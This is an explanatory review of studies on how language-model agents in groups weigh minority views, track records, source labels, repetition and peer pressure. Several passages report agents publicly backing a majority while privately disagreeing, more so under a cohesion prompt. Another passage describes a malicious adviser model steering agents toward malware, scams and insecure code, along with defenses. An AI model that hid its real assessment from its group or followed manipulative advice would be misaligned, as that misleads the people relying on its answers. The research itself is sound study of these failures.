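With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical withholding rate is 55%. The correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents withhold 30% of the time and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70% of the time. If reconsidering is no more likely to lead to the right answer than to the wrong one, γ is zero or negative, and the correct minority cannot grow even if agents never withhold.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on nine language models in August and September 2026. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel compare two candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger, but the agents' private notes reverse the result. In each of three rounds, an agent publishes a recommendation and may disclose one note. The researchers also ask the agent separately for its private answer and tell it that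 nobody will see the reply.

As predicted, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above the critical rate. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Asking agents to be honest reduced withholding, while asking them to value cohesion increased it. Some of that increase came from agents following the cohesion prompt, which said that contradicting the group was "costly".

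However, the withholding rate is a poor measure of hidden disagreement. It counts every agent that disagreed in the previous round and now publicly supports the majority, including any whose private answer has also changed and that may have been persuaded. Only an agent whose private answer still differs is concealing anything, and even then, as Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge, the private answer may not be what the model believes.

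A follow-up experiment on four models tested how much concealment matters. Forcing agents always to withhold removed nearly all the gain from discussion, while forbidding them to withhold increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had little hidden disagreement to reveal.

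The models that reason before answering instead mostly disclosed notes that supported their own recommendation, which can mislead a group even if every agent is sincere. Suppose the briefing that all five panellists read contains one finding for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker, and each panellist also has two notes of its own for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. The full evidence favours the stronger candidate by 11 findings to 8, but each agent at first sees only three findings for that candidate and four for the other, so it recommends the weaker one. If every agent then shares only its note for the weaker candidate, each sees eight findings for that candidate and three for the stronger, and the group becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

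GPT-4o-mini disclosed more of the decisive evidence than the reasoning models did and used it less well, but it still gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off also increased the gain, mainly because agents were less likely to privately adopt the majority's answer. An agent that follows shared notes favouring the wrong candidate is responding correctly to a biased selection of evidence, so these results don't show that reasoning models weigh evidence badly.

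### Correct minorities in medical teams

Hidden-profile tasks guarantee that the private evidence matters. In *MedAgentAudit*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for lost minority views in systems built for medical questions. In these systems, several agents act as doctors or reviewers, and another agent often combines their opinions. In one case, an agent correctly read a scan as showing enlarged ventricles, but the others outvoted it.

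The current version of the audit covers 14,400 cases from six systems and six sets of questions. All the agents in a case used the same model, drawn from a group including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. An automated auditor, also based on Gemini 3 Flash, checked the discussions for ten kinds of failure. It found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. The rate was 17% to 19% at steps in the second and third rounds. Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so cases that reach later rounds are more likely to involve a disagreement.

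Press coverage gives a much higher figure, 24% to 38%, which matches the range of system averages in the first version of the paper. That version sorted cases into four patterns by whether the majority was right at the start and whether it prevailed. The figure is the share of sorted cases labelled as a correct minority giving way to a wrong majority.

These labels can't all be right. On the hardest set of questions, the first version put about 80% of cases in this category for most systems, which is close to those systems' overall error rates. According to the same paper, the most common cause of failure is errors shared by all the agents. The category therefore almost certainly includes many cases in which no agent had the right answer, so the range doesn't measure how often correct minorities lose.

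The 5.11% is a better estimate, but it is a share of all audited cases, so it also isn't the probability that a correct minority loses. That probability would be about one half if 10% of the cases contained a correct minority, and about one tenth if 50% did.

The auditor also makes mistakes. When medical experts checked 40 of its decisions on this failure, they rejected 6 of the 20 cases it had flagged and found no missed cases among the other 20. If these error rates held across all cases, the true figure would be closer to 3.6%. But 20 cases are too few to rule out missed failures, and if 5% of the unflagged cases were real failures, the figure would rise by nearly 5 percentage points. The experts agreed only moderately about what counted as suppression.

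Even an accurate count of how often a correct minority is outvoted would not show that the agents weighed the evidence badly. If three independent agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but two wrong agents outvote a correct one on 9.6% of questions. Majority voting is still the best available rule, because nobody knows in advance which agent is right. The agents in each of these medical systems run on the same model, so calling one of them a radiologist gives little reason to trust it more than the others. The agent that read the scan correctly interpreted the case better than the others did, but it held no fact that they couldn't have known.

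Vote counting is harder to defend when one agent gives a clearly better argument. In the first version, another model rated the arguments, and the final decision followed the majority instead of the best-rated argument in 3% to 46% of cases, depending on the system. The rate rose from 20.7% to 35.1% as discussions went on. These figures depend on the rating model's judgement, but they suggest that some systems discard evidence when making the final decision.

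Between the first proposals and the conclusion, the systems also lost 11% to 63% of the facts the auditor considered necessary for a correct diagnosis. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a short conclusion can rely on a fact without repeating it.

These systems may lose evidence, but their overall accuracy is close to that of one model working alone. Adding up the results reported in the current version gives 73.7% for single models and 73.3% to 74.3% for five of the six systems. The sixth, HealthcareAgent, scores 70.2%. It is the only one with dedicated safety reviewers, which check an initial analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.

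### When one warning overrides the group

Safety reviewers can give a minority view too much influence. On 100 medical exam questions in the first version of the audit, a wrong minority in HealthcareAgent overturned a right majority ten times, while a right minority overturned a wrong majority once. The current version describes a related failure in which the system reports any abnormality an agent mentions, so an unsupported claim overrides a well-supported finding that the patient is normal.

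DiscernBench, a benchmark from November 2026, is further evidence that models don't always neglect minority opinions. A lone recommendation to escalate often decided the outcome, and many of these overrides were wrong.

Unlike an ordinary minority answer, a warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong, because missing a real problem can do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose four independent reviewers check a payment for fraud, and each is right 80% of the time. One recommends escalation and three don't. If half of all payments reviewed are fraudulent, the probability that this one is fraudulent is about 6%. If missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, escalation is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The team should therefore escalate, even though 94% of such escalations will be unnecessary. If only 10% of payments reviewed are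 fraudulent, the probability falls to 0.7%, and the team should not escalate.

One reviewer's warning can also be stronger evidence than three reviewers finding nothing. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all frauds but raises a false alarm on only 5% of honest payments. A warning then multiplies the odds of fraud by 10, while each reviewer who finds nothing roughly halves them. If the odds start even, one warning and three clear reports leave them at about 1.5 to 1 in favour of fraud. Following the majority would therefore give the wrong answer, even if missing a fraud and raising a false alarm were equally harmful.

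A high rate of wrong overrides therefore doesn't by itself show that a team gave a warning too much weight. Whether the weight was too great depends on how common the problem is, how often reviewers miss it and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same applies to ignored warnings. The first version of the medical audit counted any output that didn't carry the highest level of clinical risk as a mismatch. All six systems had average mismatch rates above 70%, but a system could have avoided every mismatch by treating every patient as an emergency.

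Disagreement can also make a group less accurate. On the three original evacuation-style tasks, groups of four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents were right 88.9% of the time after discussion. When Li and colleagues told one of the four to take an adversarial stance, accuracy fell to 30.6%. If only that agent had changed its answers, accuracy could not have fallen below about 64%, so the other three must also have done worse. For GPT-4.1, however, one adversarial agent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%.

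These results contradict the general claim that models underweight minorities. Li and colleagues' disclosure test shows that two models can use a fact from a single agent almost perfectly when everyone sees it, and a lone objection or warning can sway a group that was right. The narrower claim that teams often fail to bring out what their members know has much better support. But the evidence for it comes mostly from tasks in which the unshared facts are true and decisive, so an agent that trusted every lone report would look ideal. That agent would do badly on tasks where the shared facts point to the right answer and the lone report is mistaken.

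## Recognising a reliable source and acting on it

Showing a lone report to every agent doesn't establish whether the report is true. When sources disagree, a track record is often the best guide to which of them to believe. To use one, an agent has to recognise which source has the better record and then let that change its answer. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured these steps separately in 13 models and found that several recognise the better source almost perfectly but hardly let it affect their answers.

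Their benchmark has 500 short fictional scenarios. In one, the question is whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and messengers later relay what two observers saw. The scenario also lists eight earlier reports from each observer and whether a check confirmed each one. A good observer was right in seven of the eight reports, and a poor one in four.

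For the history swap mentioned earlier, the experimenters exchange the track records of an observer who supports answer A and one who supports answer B. The swap effect is

Δ = P(model picks B | B's source has the better record) − P(model picks B | A's source has the better record).

A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The experimenters used separate requests to ask which observer had been right more often, so the answer to that question was never in the model's input when it made its choice. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

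| Model | Recognises the better source (%) | Swap effect | Independence effect | Event-time effect | Text-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
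| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models nearly always identified the better source, and their occasional failures to do so don't explain the low swap effects. In the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B identified the better source both times, its swap effect is still 0.7 points.

### Whether a small effect is a mistake

The choices have no official right answer, but the Bayesian benchmark gives some guidance. By Laplace's rule, an observer who was right seven times out of eight has an 80% chance of being right next time, and one who was right four times out of eight has a 50% chance. The poor observer's report therefore provides no evidence, while the good observer's report favours its answer by 4 to 1. With no other evidence, a model should always side with the good observer.

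But the model also has a trusted record from 10:00. If that record supports A and the model thinks there is more than an 80% chance that nobody has moved the binder since, it should answer A even when the good observer says B, and its swap effect should be zero. The observers' evidence was also incomplete, because part of the label identifying the object was missing, so the old record could outweigh it even if the model were less sure that the record still held. The scenarios don't state how often things change between 10:00 and 14:00, so a swap effect of zero could be reasonable caution and one of 100 could be too much trust.

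The recognition scores also overstate how well some models judge reliability. A model can pass the recognition test by ranking two sources, but to weigh them it needs some idea of how much their reliability differs. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B called their records equal in 0.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 4.3%, while Grok 4.3 always did. In a follow-up on six Qwen models, Qwen3.8-27B recovered both observers' exact scores only 36% of the time.

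A more basic problem is that only the recognition question tells the model to look at the track records. The choice question asks which answer has better support, and the model has to reply with a single letter. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning switched off and the hosted models with their providers' settings. A Qwen model may therefore have chosen without comparing the records, rather than comparing them and ignoring the result.

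They tested part of this idea by adding the exact scores to the prompt. The swap effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, so these models had lacked information they could use. Qwen3.8-27B stayed at zero, so difficulty with counting doesn't explain why it fails to use track records in these scenarios.

### Track records against other cues

In another part of the benchmark, the two messages agree. The experimenters vary whether the observers both have good records or both have poor ones, how complete the evidence is, and whether the messages come from separate observations or relay the same one. The independence effect is how much more often a model follows the messages when the observations are separate.

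GPT-5.4 responded mainly to separate observations, while GPT-6 Sol responded almost entirely to good track records. Separate observations raised GPT-5.4's tendency to follow the messages by 70.2 points, and good track records raised it by 10.9. For GPT-6 Sol, the corresponding differences were 0.7 and 94.3 points.

GPT-6 Sol's result of 0.7 could be correct, although it looks like a failure to notice copying. If one report from a good observer is enough to override the 10:00 record, a second can't change the choice. If the observers are no better than chance, neither one report nor two should change it. In another test that also compared separate observations with a shared one, the model showed an effect of 42.3 points.

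GPT-5.4's effect, on the other hand, is too large. The 70.2 points are an average over good and poor track records. When both observers have been right only half the time, two independent reports are no more informative than one, so independence shouldn't matter. Even if independence decided every case with good observers, the average could not exceed 50 points. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (55.0 points) are above that limit. Unless they assume that observers are generally better than their records suggest, they are giving weight to agreement between uninformative sources.

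The event-time effect is the effect of moving the reported observation from 08:00 to 12:00. The trusted record is from 10:00, so an 08:00 observation is out of date and this change should matter a lot. The order of the paragraphs should not matter. GPT-6 Sol came close to both ideals. Qwen3.5-27B was nearly as sensitive to a report's position in the text as to the time of the event, and it favoured whatever came last. InternVL3.5-14B favoured whatever came first, by 39.4 points.

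Repeating a report through the same messenger should also not affect how often a model follows it. But repetition made Claude Opus 4.7 follow the report 17.3 points more often and GPT-6 Sol 23.0 points less often, so even the model that used track records most cleanly reacted to something irrelevant.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss almost all of this, because each of the seven models in the table was right at least 96.8% of the time when a final trusted record stated where the binder was at 14:00.

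### Restated facts and an explicit rule

To test whether the low swap effects could be changed, Zhang and colleagues added text just before the final question in all 500 scenarios, but only for three Qwen models. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
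| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts as an organised record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised record plus a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule instructed the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It added no facts and favoured neither answer. In the two larger models, it raised the swap effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points over the organised record alone, which was hardly better than prose. These models could identify the better source and were shown its record again, but they used that record consistently only when instructed to consider reliability.

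Part of that gain comes from the model following the instruction, since the rule names the cue that the swap measures. The gain shows that the effect can grow, but not that the result is right. The rule also changed the effects of other cues. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of replacing a shared observation with a separate one rose from 54.2 to 73.4 points, while the event-time effect fell by 11.8 points.

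Qwen3.5-9B ignored track records under every condition, but the rule raised its response to separate observations from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Irrelevant text alone reduced Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to paragraph order from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so some of the apparent improvement in handling evidence may come from having any extra text between the reports and the question.

### A report's accuracy and its staying power

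Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure how firmly a model holds a belief, which a forced choice can't show. They give the model a belief about a coin, then show it new tosses and see how far the belief moves. They define the belief's content as the current estimate and its weight as the number of new tosses the belief is worth.

One way they set the belief is to have a source report the probability of heads, after telling the model that the source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Suppose the source reports a 75% chance of heads, and assume that an inaccurate report carries no information. The model's estimate should then be 74% if the source is 95% accurate and 64% if it is 55% accurate. If sixteen tosses then produce only four heads, the source's record should hardly matter any more. Both estimates should fall to about 28%,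 because a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is so unlikely to give this result that even the more accurate source's report is almost certainly wrong.

Models don't reliably abandon a reported rate in this way. Li and colleagues asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and, separately, for the chance of heads on the next toss. Both answers should imply the same rate, but with one question new tosses never moved the estimate away from the reported rate, and with the other the reported rate carried as much weight as 54 tosses. At that weight, a belief of 75% would still be at about 64% after the sixteen tosses in the example.

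The form of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. In a test of nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 earlier tosses should have received a weight of 64. The models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 in either form. A prompt can also list or summarise a source's track record, so models might well trust the source more or less depending on how the same history is presented. That would fit the jump in two Qwen models when the experimenters added exact scores.

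### Betting on people and algorithms

How much a model trusts a source depends on what it already assumes about that kind of source, as well as on the source's track record. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares the trust that models state with the trust that their choices reveal. Its main results come from eight models in the GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 families, tested in mid-2024.

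Asked to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, with no information about how well either performed, all eight models rated the human higher on average. The gap ranged from 5 points out of 100 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. (Credentials without a track record are the subject of the next section.)

The models then saw ten predictions each from the human and the algorithm, together with the outcomes, and bet $100 on which would do better next. One had been right nine times and the other five. The human had the better record in half the trials, so a model that followed the records would have bet on the algorithm 50% of the time. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models together bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. When the task was predicting whether offenders would reoffend, Llama 3 8B always bet on the algorithm, even when the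 human had the better record.

Unlike the history swap, this test has a right answer, and these models often got it wrong. The labels were at least partly responsible, since the bias didn't appear when the experimenters called the two predictors A and B. Larger models did better, and GPT-4 Turbo usually picked the better predictor under either label.

The models may not have contradicted themselves. Their ratings were of experts and algorithms in general, while their bets were on two particular predictors with known results. A model could consistently rate cardiologists as more trustworthy than software and still bet on software that had just outperformed a cardiologist. The mistake was betting on software that had just done much worse than the expert.

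Newer models mostly lack that fault. Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 generations. These models picked the better predictor more often and showed only a borderline preference for algorithms. Their stated ratings had moved close to neutral, but favoured algorithms slightly more than their bets did, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

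### Learning reliability from experience

In all these experiments, the prompt shows which earlier reports were correct. An agent working with others would have to build this record itself, often without learning who was right.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz in which a model sees its own and its peers' answers from earlier rounds. Each peer has a trust level of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This is the share of earlier rounds in which the peer gave the same answer as the model, not the peer's accuracy.

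When nobody reveals the correct answers, a model can judge a peer's accuracy by how often the two agree, as the volunteers judging dots did with each other, but only if the two make mistakes independently. A peer that has always agreed with the model, and that the model therefore trusts most, has been right exactly as often as the model has. If the model was right 70% of the time, so was the peer. When the two disagree, their history gives the model no reason to prefer the peer's answer to its own.

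On the final question, a peer's trust level is even less informative. Each peer randomly repeats the model's original answer, gives a plausible wrong alternative, or gives a third answer, which is right only if the model was wrong. On questions with more than two options, a peer is therefore right a third of the time whatever its trust level. Giving trusted peers more weight would not make a model more accurate, so KAIROS can show whether a model responds to past agreement, but the model can't score higher by judging sources well.

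Song and colleagues found that models typically lose more right answers to peers than they gain from them. The study's design favours that result, because on average two thirds of a model's peers push a wrong answer when it starts out right, but only one third offer the right answer when it starts out wrong. A model that is usually right also has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

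Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, set up a fairer test, in which the model sees whether its partner succeeded and the best decision at each step is known exactly. They wrote 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to delegate a job, check the work or pay for a backup. One scenario has three jobs, the first and last of the same type:

1. The partner is good at this type of job with probability 70%. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%.
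2. If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good rises to 87.5%. If it fails, the probability falls to 25%.
3. A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner to good or bad with equal odds. This pulls the two probabilities back to 72.5% and 35%.
4. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and a backup costs 3.5. After an early success, delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, so it is better than the backup. After an early failure, it costs 5.88, so the backup is better.

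The second job is of another type, so its outcome is irrelevant to the last job and the model should ignore it. The table gives four results for the seven models tested. The first two columns cover 36 pairs of histories that differ in what happened earlier. The best decision changes between the two histories in most pairs but stays the same in five.

| Model | Changed or kept its decision correctly (of 36) | Made the best decision both times (of 36) | Bought a test not worth its price (of 32) | Chose the first step that paid off by teaching it about a partner (of 15) |
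|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36 | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 31 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 32 | 29 | 14 | 3 |

A large swap effect doesn't prove correct weighting, as the gap between the first two columns shows. In one scenario, the best choice is an ordinary contract after a partner succeeds and a performance contract after it fails. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure, so they responded to the evidence every time but always chose the wrong contract.

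Qwen3.8 27B made the best decision both times in 25 of the 31 pairs that called for a change. It can therefore use a source's past results, even though its answers never changed in response to track records in the history swap. The partner scenarios state how past success bears on future success and attach a penalty to every mistake, while the binder scenarios leave the model to decide how much weight to give a track record.

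Several models were poor at deciding when to seek more information. Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of the 32 tests that weren't worth their price, but it missed 14 of the 15 chances to learn about a partner by arranging the work so that each partner's result would be visible. In seven matched scenarios where it could buy similar information as an explicit audit, it did so every time. It seems to seek information when an option is labelled as a check but overlook similar information when it would be a by-product of ordinary work.

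For 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability that each partner was in a good or bad state. The models no longer had to work out how reliable a partner was, so any remaining error had to come from how they used that information. The probabilities helped modestly. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that had been right, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and got five wrong. Qwen3.8 27B went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but most of its corrected decisions had originally been invalid replies, not bad choices. These counts are small because most decisions were already right, but they show that a model can be given a partner's exact reliability and still choose the wrong action.

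### Harmful advice that agents rate as harmful

When an adviser has no track record, an agent can judge only the advice itself. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this in three tasks: finding a safe download among websites that carry malware, picking the best offer among online listings that include a scam, and choosing the code change that fixes a security flaw. The October 2026 version of the study covers six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-5 played the adviser, which had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead.

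Working alone, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. Results for single models are rough because there were four website tasks and ten of each other type.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (works completely against the goal) to 1 (best possible). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but trust it naively anyway. This is the same gap between recognition and use, but the evidence is indirect because comparing averages doesn't show how often an agent followed advice it had rated as harmful. As with the track records, asking for a rating also prompts an assessment that the agent might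 not otherwise have made.

Whether the agents trusted the adviser too much depends on how common malicious advisers are. With these averages, an agent that behaves as the six models did gains from having an adviser if fewer than about a third of advisers are malicious (19.9 ÷ 60.5). On the open web, that much trust might be reasonable when looking for restaurant tips but very unwise when looking for pirated video games, as in the website task.

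The agent recovered 18.1 of the lost points when given a two-sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative and should be ignored unless the agent believed it was correct. A program built around the model recovered 36.4 points. It queries the model in separate contexts about what the adviser wants, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. It then uses the rating to estimate how useful the adviser is, and follows the adviser only if that estimate is higher than the model's own success rate.

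The program protects agents mostly by making them ignore the adviser. The estimate starts at 0.5, and in a task with a single decision, a positive rating of v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone will therefore follow advice over its own choice only if the advice is rated above 0.89, and helpful advice averages just 0.54. Consistent with this, agents using the program succeeded about 67% of the time with a malicious adviser and 74% with a helpful one, close to the 71% they achieved with no adviser.

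## Trust in experts, institutions and other models

An agent often knows only what kind of source it is dealing with. It can see that a page belongs to a government agency, or a user may mention that a doctor gave them the answer, but it has no earlier reports from that source to check. A label such as "expert" or "government" is then only indirect evidence of the source's reliability, because the agent must infer it from how reliable sources of that kind tend to be.

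Giving weight to a label can still be reasonable. If specialists are right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions in their field and friends are right 70% of the time, a specialist's report has a log-odds weight of 1.73 and a friend's 0.85, so one specialist should count about as much as two friends. If a fifth of the people introduced as specialists are right only half the time, the average reliability falls to 78% and the weight to 1.27.

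Source labels also matter more on some topics than on others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the models two versions of the same text under different source names and asked which was better. The models chose the version from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health but only 19% of the time for papers about computer vision, much as an informed reader would.

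The models handled other credentials less sensibly. Some favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Many treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave it in years or as a founding date. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave the outlet's name, but in only 53% when it gave the outlet's handle on X.

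### Source standing against repetition

If models trust some kinds of source more than others, one reliable source might outweigh several weak ones. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this in January 2026 in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The experiment used invented facts and sources so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation, identical except for one value. In one conflict, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986, and the other table gives it as 14 August 1987. The model had to choose one of the two values.

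Schuster and colleagues first recorded the probability that a model gave each value when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured the change. If the probability of a value rises from 50% to 65% when the prompt attributes it to a government agency and the rival value to a social media user, the model's preference for the government agency is 15 percentage points. They showed every pair of tables in both orders.

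The models' combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Academic titles had only a small effect.

The ranking stayed largely the same when the models could also reply "Can't be answered". Most models rarely gave that reply, although it would have been reasonable because the two values were equally plausible and the sources were unknown.

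Asking models which source is more credible is less reliable than observing their choices. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's choices but was stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way.

Schuster and colleagues then tested the highest-ranked source, a government agency, against the lowest-ranked, social media users. The agency gave one value, and the users gave a different value, presented in one of three formats.

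| How the social media value appeared | Average change in preference (points) | Value that models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.90 | Social media |
| One table that names both users as its sources | 6.17 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

All 13 models switched to the social media value when its table appeared twice. With two different users, that could be the right answer. If the government agency is right 90% of the time, two independent users outweigh it when each is right more than 75% of the time. But the models stayed with the agency when a single table listed both users' names, although it contained exactly the same evidence. When one user's table appeared twice, the change was 89% as large as with two users, even though the repeated table added no second source.

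The models therefore still favored the government when a second source opposed it, but not when the same opposing text appeared twice. This is the simplest form of double counting, and it fits the presence explanation for conformity better than the other two. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so source labels still had some effect.

In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, copies from a single outlet did not persuade Llama 3.2 3B, one of these 13 models. But the model could reject the claim in that experiment, whereas in the study of all 13 models it had to pick one of two values, so repetition may have acted as a tiebreaker.

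The models also answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Schuster and colleagues told them to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them, but this usually did not restore the original ranking. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did in the study by Shao and colleagues when the prompt stated how dependent the reports were.

### Experts, friends and other models

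In February 2026, Bajaj and Tiganj compared the influence of human experts, friends and other language models. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 questions from each of three datasets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgement). They told the models in the prompt that one, three, five or nine members of a group had all given the same answer.

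The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine experts or nine other models had all given it. The last column shows the range of the four models' error rates when there was no group.

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other models | No group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

The model would have given some of these wrong answers anyway. On BoolQ, nine other models raised the error rate by about 5 points, while nine experts raised it by about 25, roughly five times as much. Friends had almost the same effect as other models.

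Whether the models deferred too much depends on whether they should have believed the user's account of the experts. If nine independent experts are each right 85% of the time, their agreement favours an answer by about 6 million to 1, and even a very confident model should change its answer. But if there is a 20% chance that the user invented the panel and picked its answer at random, the odds fall to 2.9 to 1, which isn't enough to overturn an answer that the model is 90% sure of. A single expert with the same chance of being invented would give higher odds, 3.5 to 1, because nine real experts of this quality would all agree on the right answer only 23% of the time, which makes a report that they did suspicious.

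For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far a wrong group moved the log-odds of the model's answer. Nine experts moved them by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Per group member, these shifts match what the benchmark would give for independent sources that are right 71%, 60% and 56% of the time. The experts' combined shift multiplies the odds by about 2,900, far more than an unverified panel warrants, even though 71% seems modest for an expert. The comparison is rough because the probabilities a model gives to single-word answers may be poorly calibrated.

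In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. Models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they sided with a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. They sided with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time, so they preferred another model's answer to a friend's. The preference for humans over other LLMs, which the study's subtitle attributes to human experts, therefore depended on the person being described as an expert. None of the prompts described a language model as an expert, so the study can't show whether being human adds anything.

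### Group membership

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer and colleagues reported an apparently conflicting result. They told each of 12 open-weight models which group it belonged to, then showed it seven peers, from its own group or another, who all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the groups were arbitrary ("Group Blue" and "Group Green"). In the others, they were AI assistants and human participants, or the model's own family and GPT models. The table shows how often models switched to the peers' answer.

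| Conformity (%) | No groups | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colours | 13.3 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistants and humans | 13.3 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model families | 13.3 | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 13.3 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Average with step-by-step reasoning | 6.7 | 8.1 | 5.6 |

Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Abrams and colleagues in which people showed a much larger effect. Conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the participants' own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

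The two studies of models mostly measure different things. Bajaj and Tiganj found that expertise increases a source's influence, while Soffer and colleagues compared AI assistants with human participants who had no stated expertise. The closest counterparts to those participants in Bajaj and Tiganj's study are the friends, who had no more influence than other models in groups and less in a direct disagreement. So in both studies, ordinary people had no advantage over other models. Soffer and colleagues also told the model which group it belonged to, which Bajaj and Tiganj did not.

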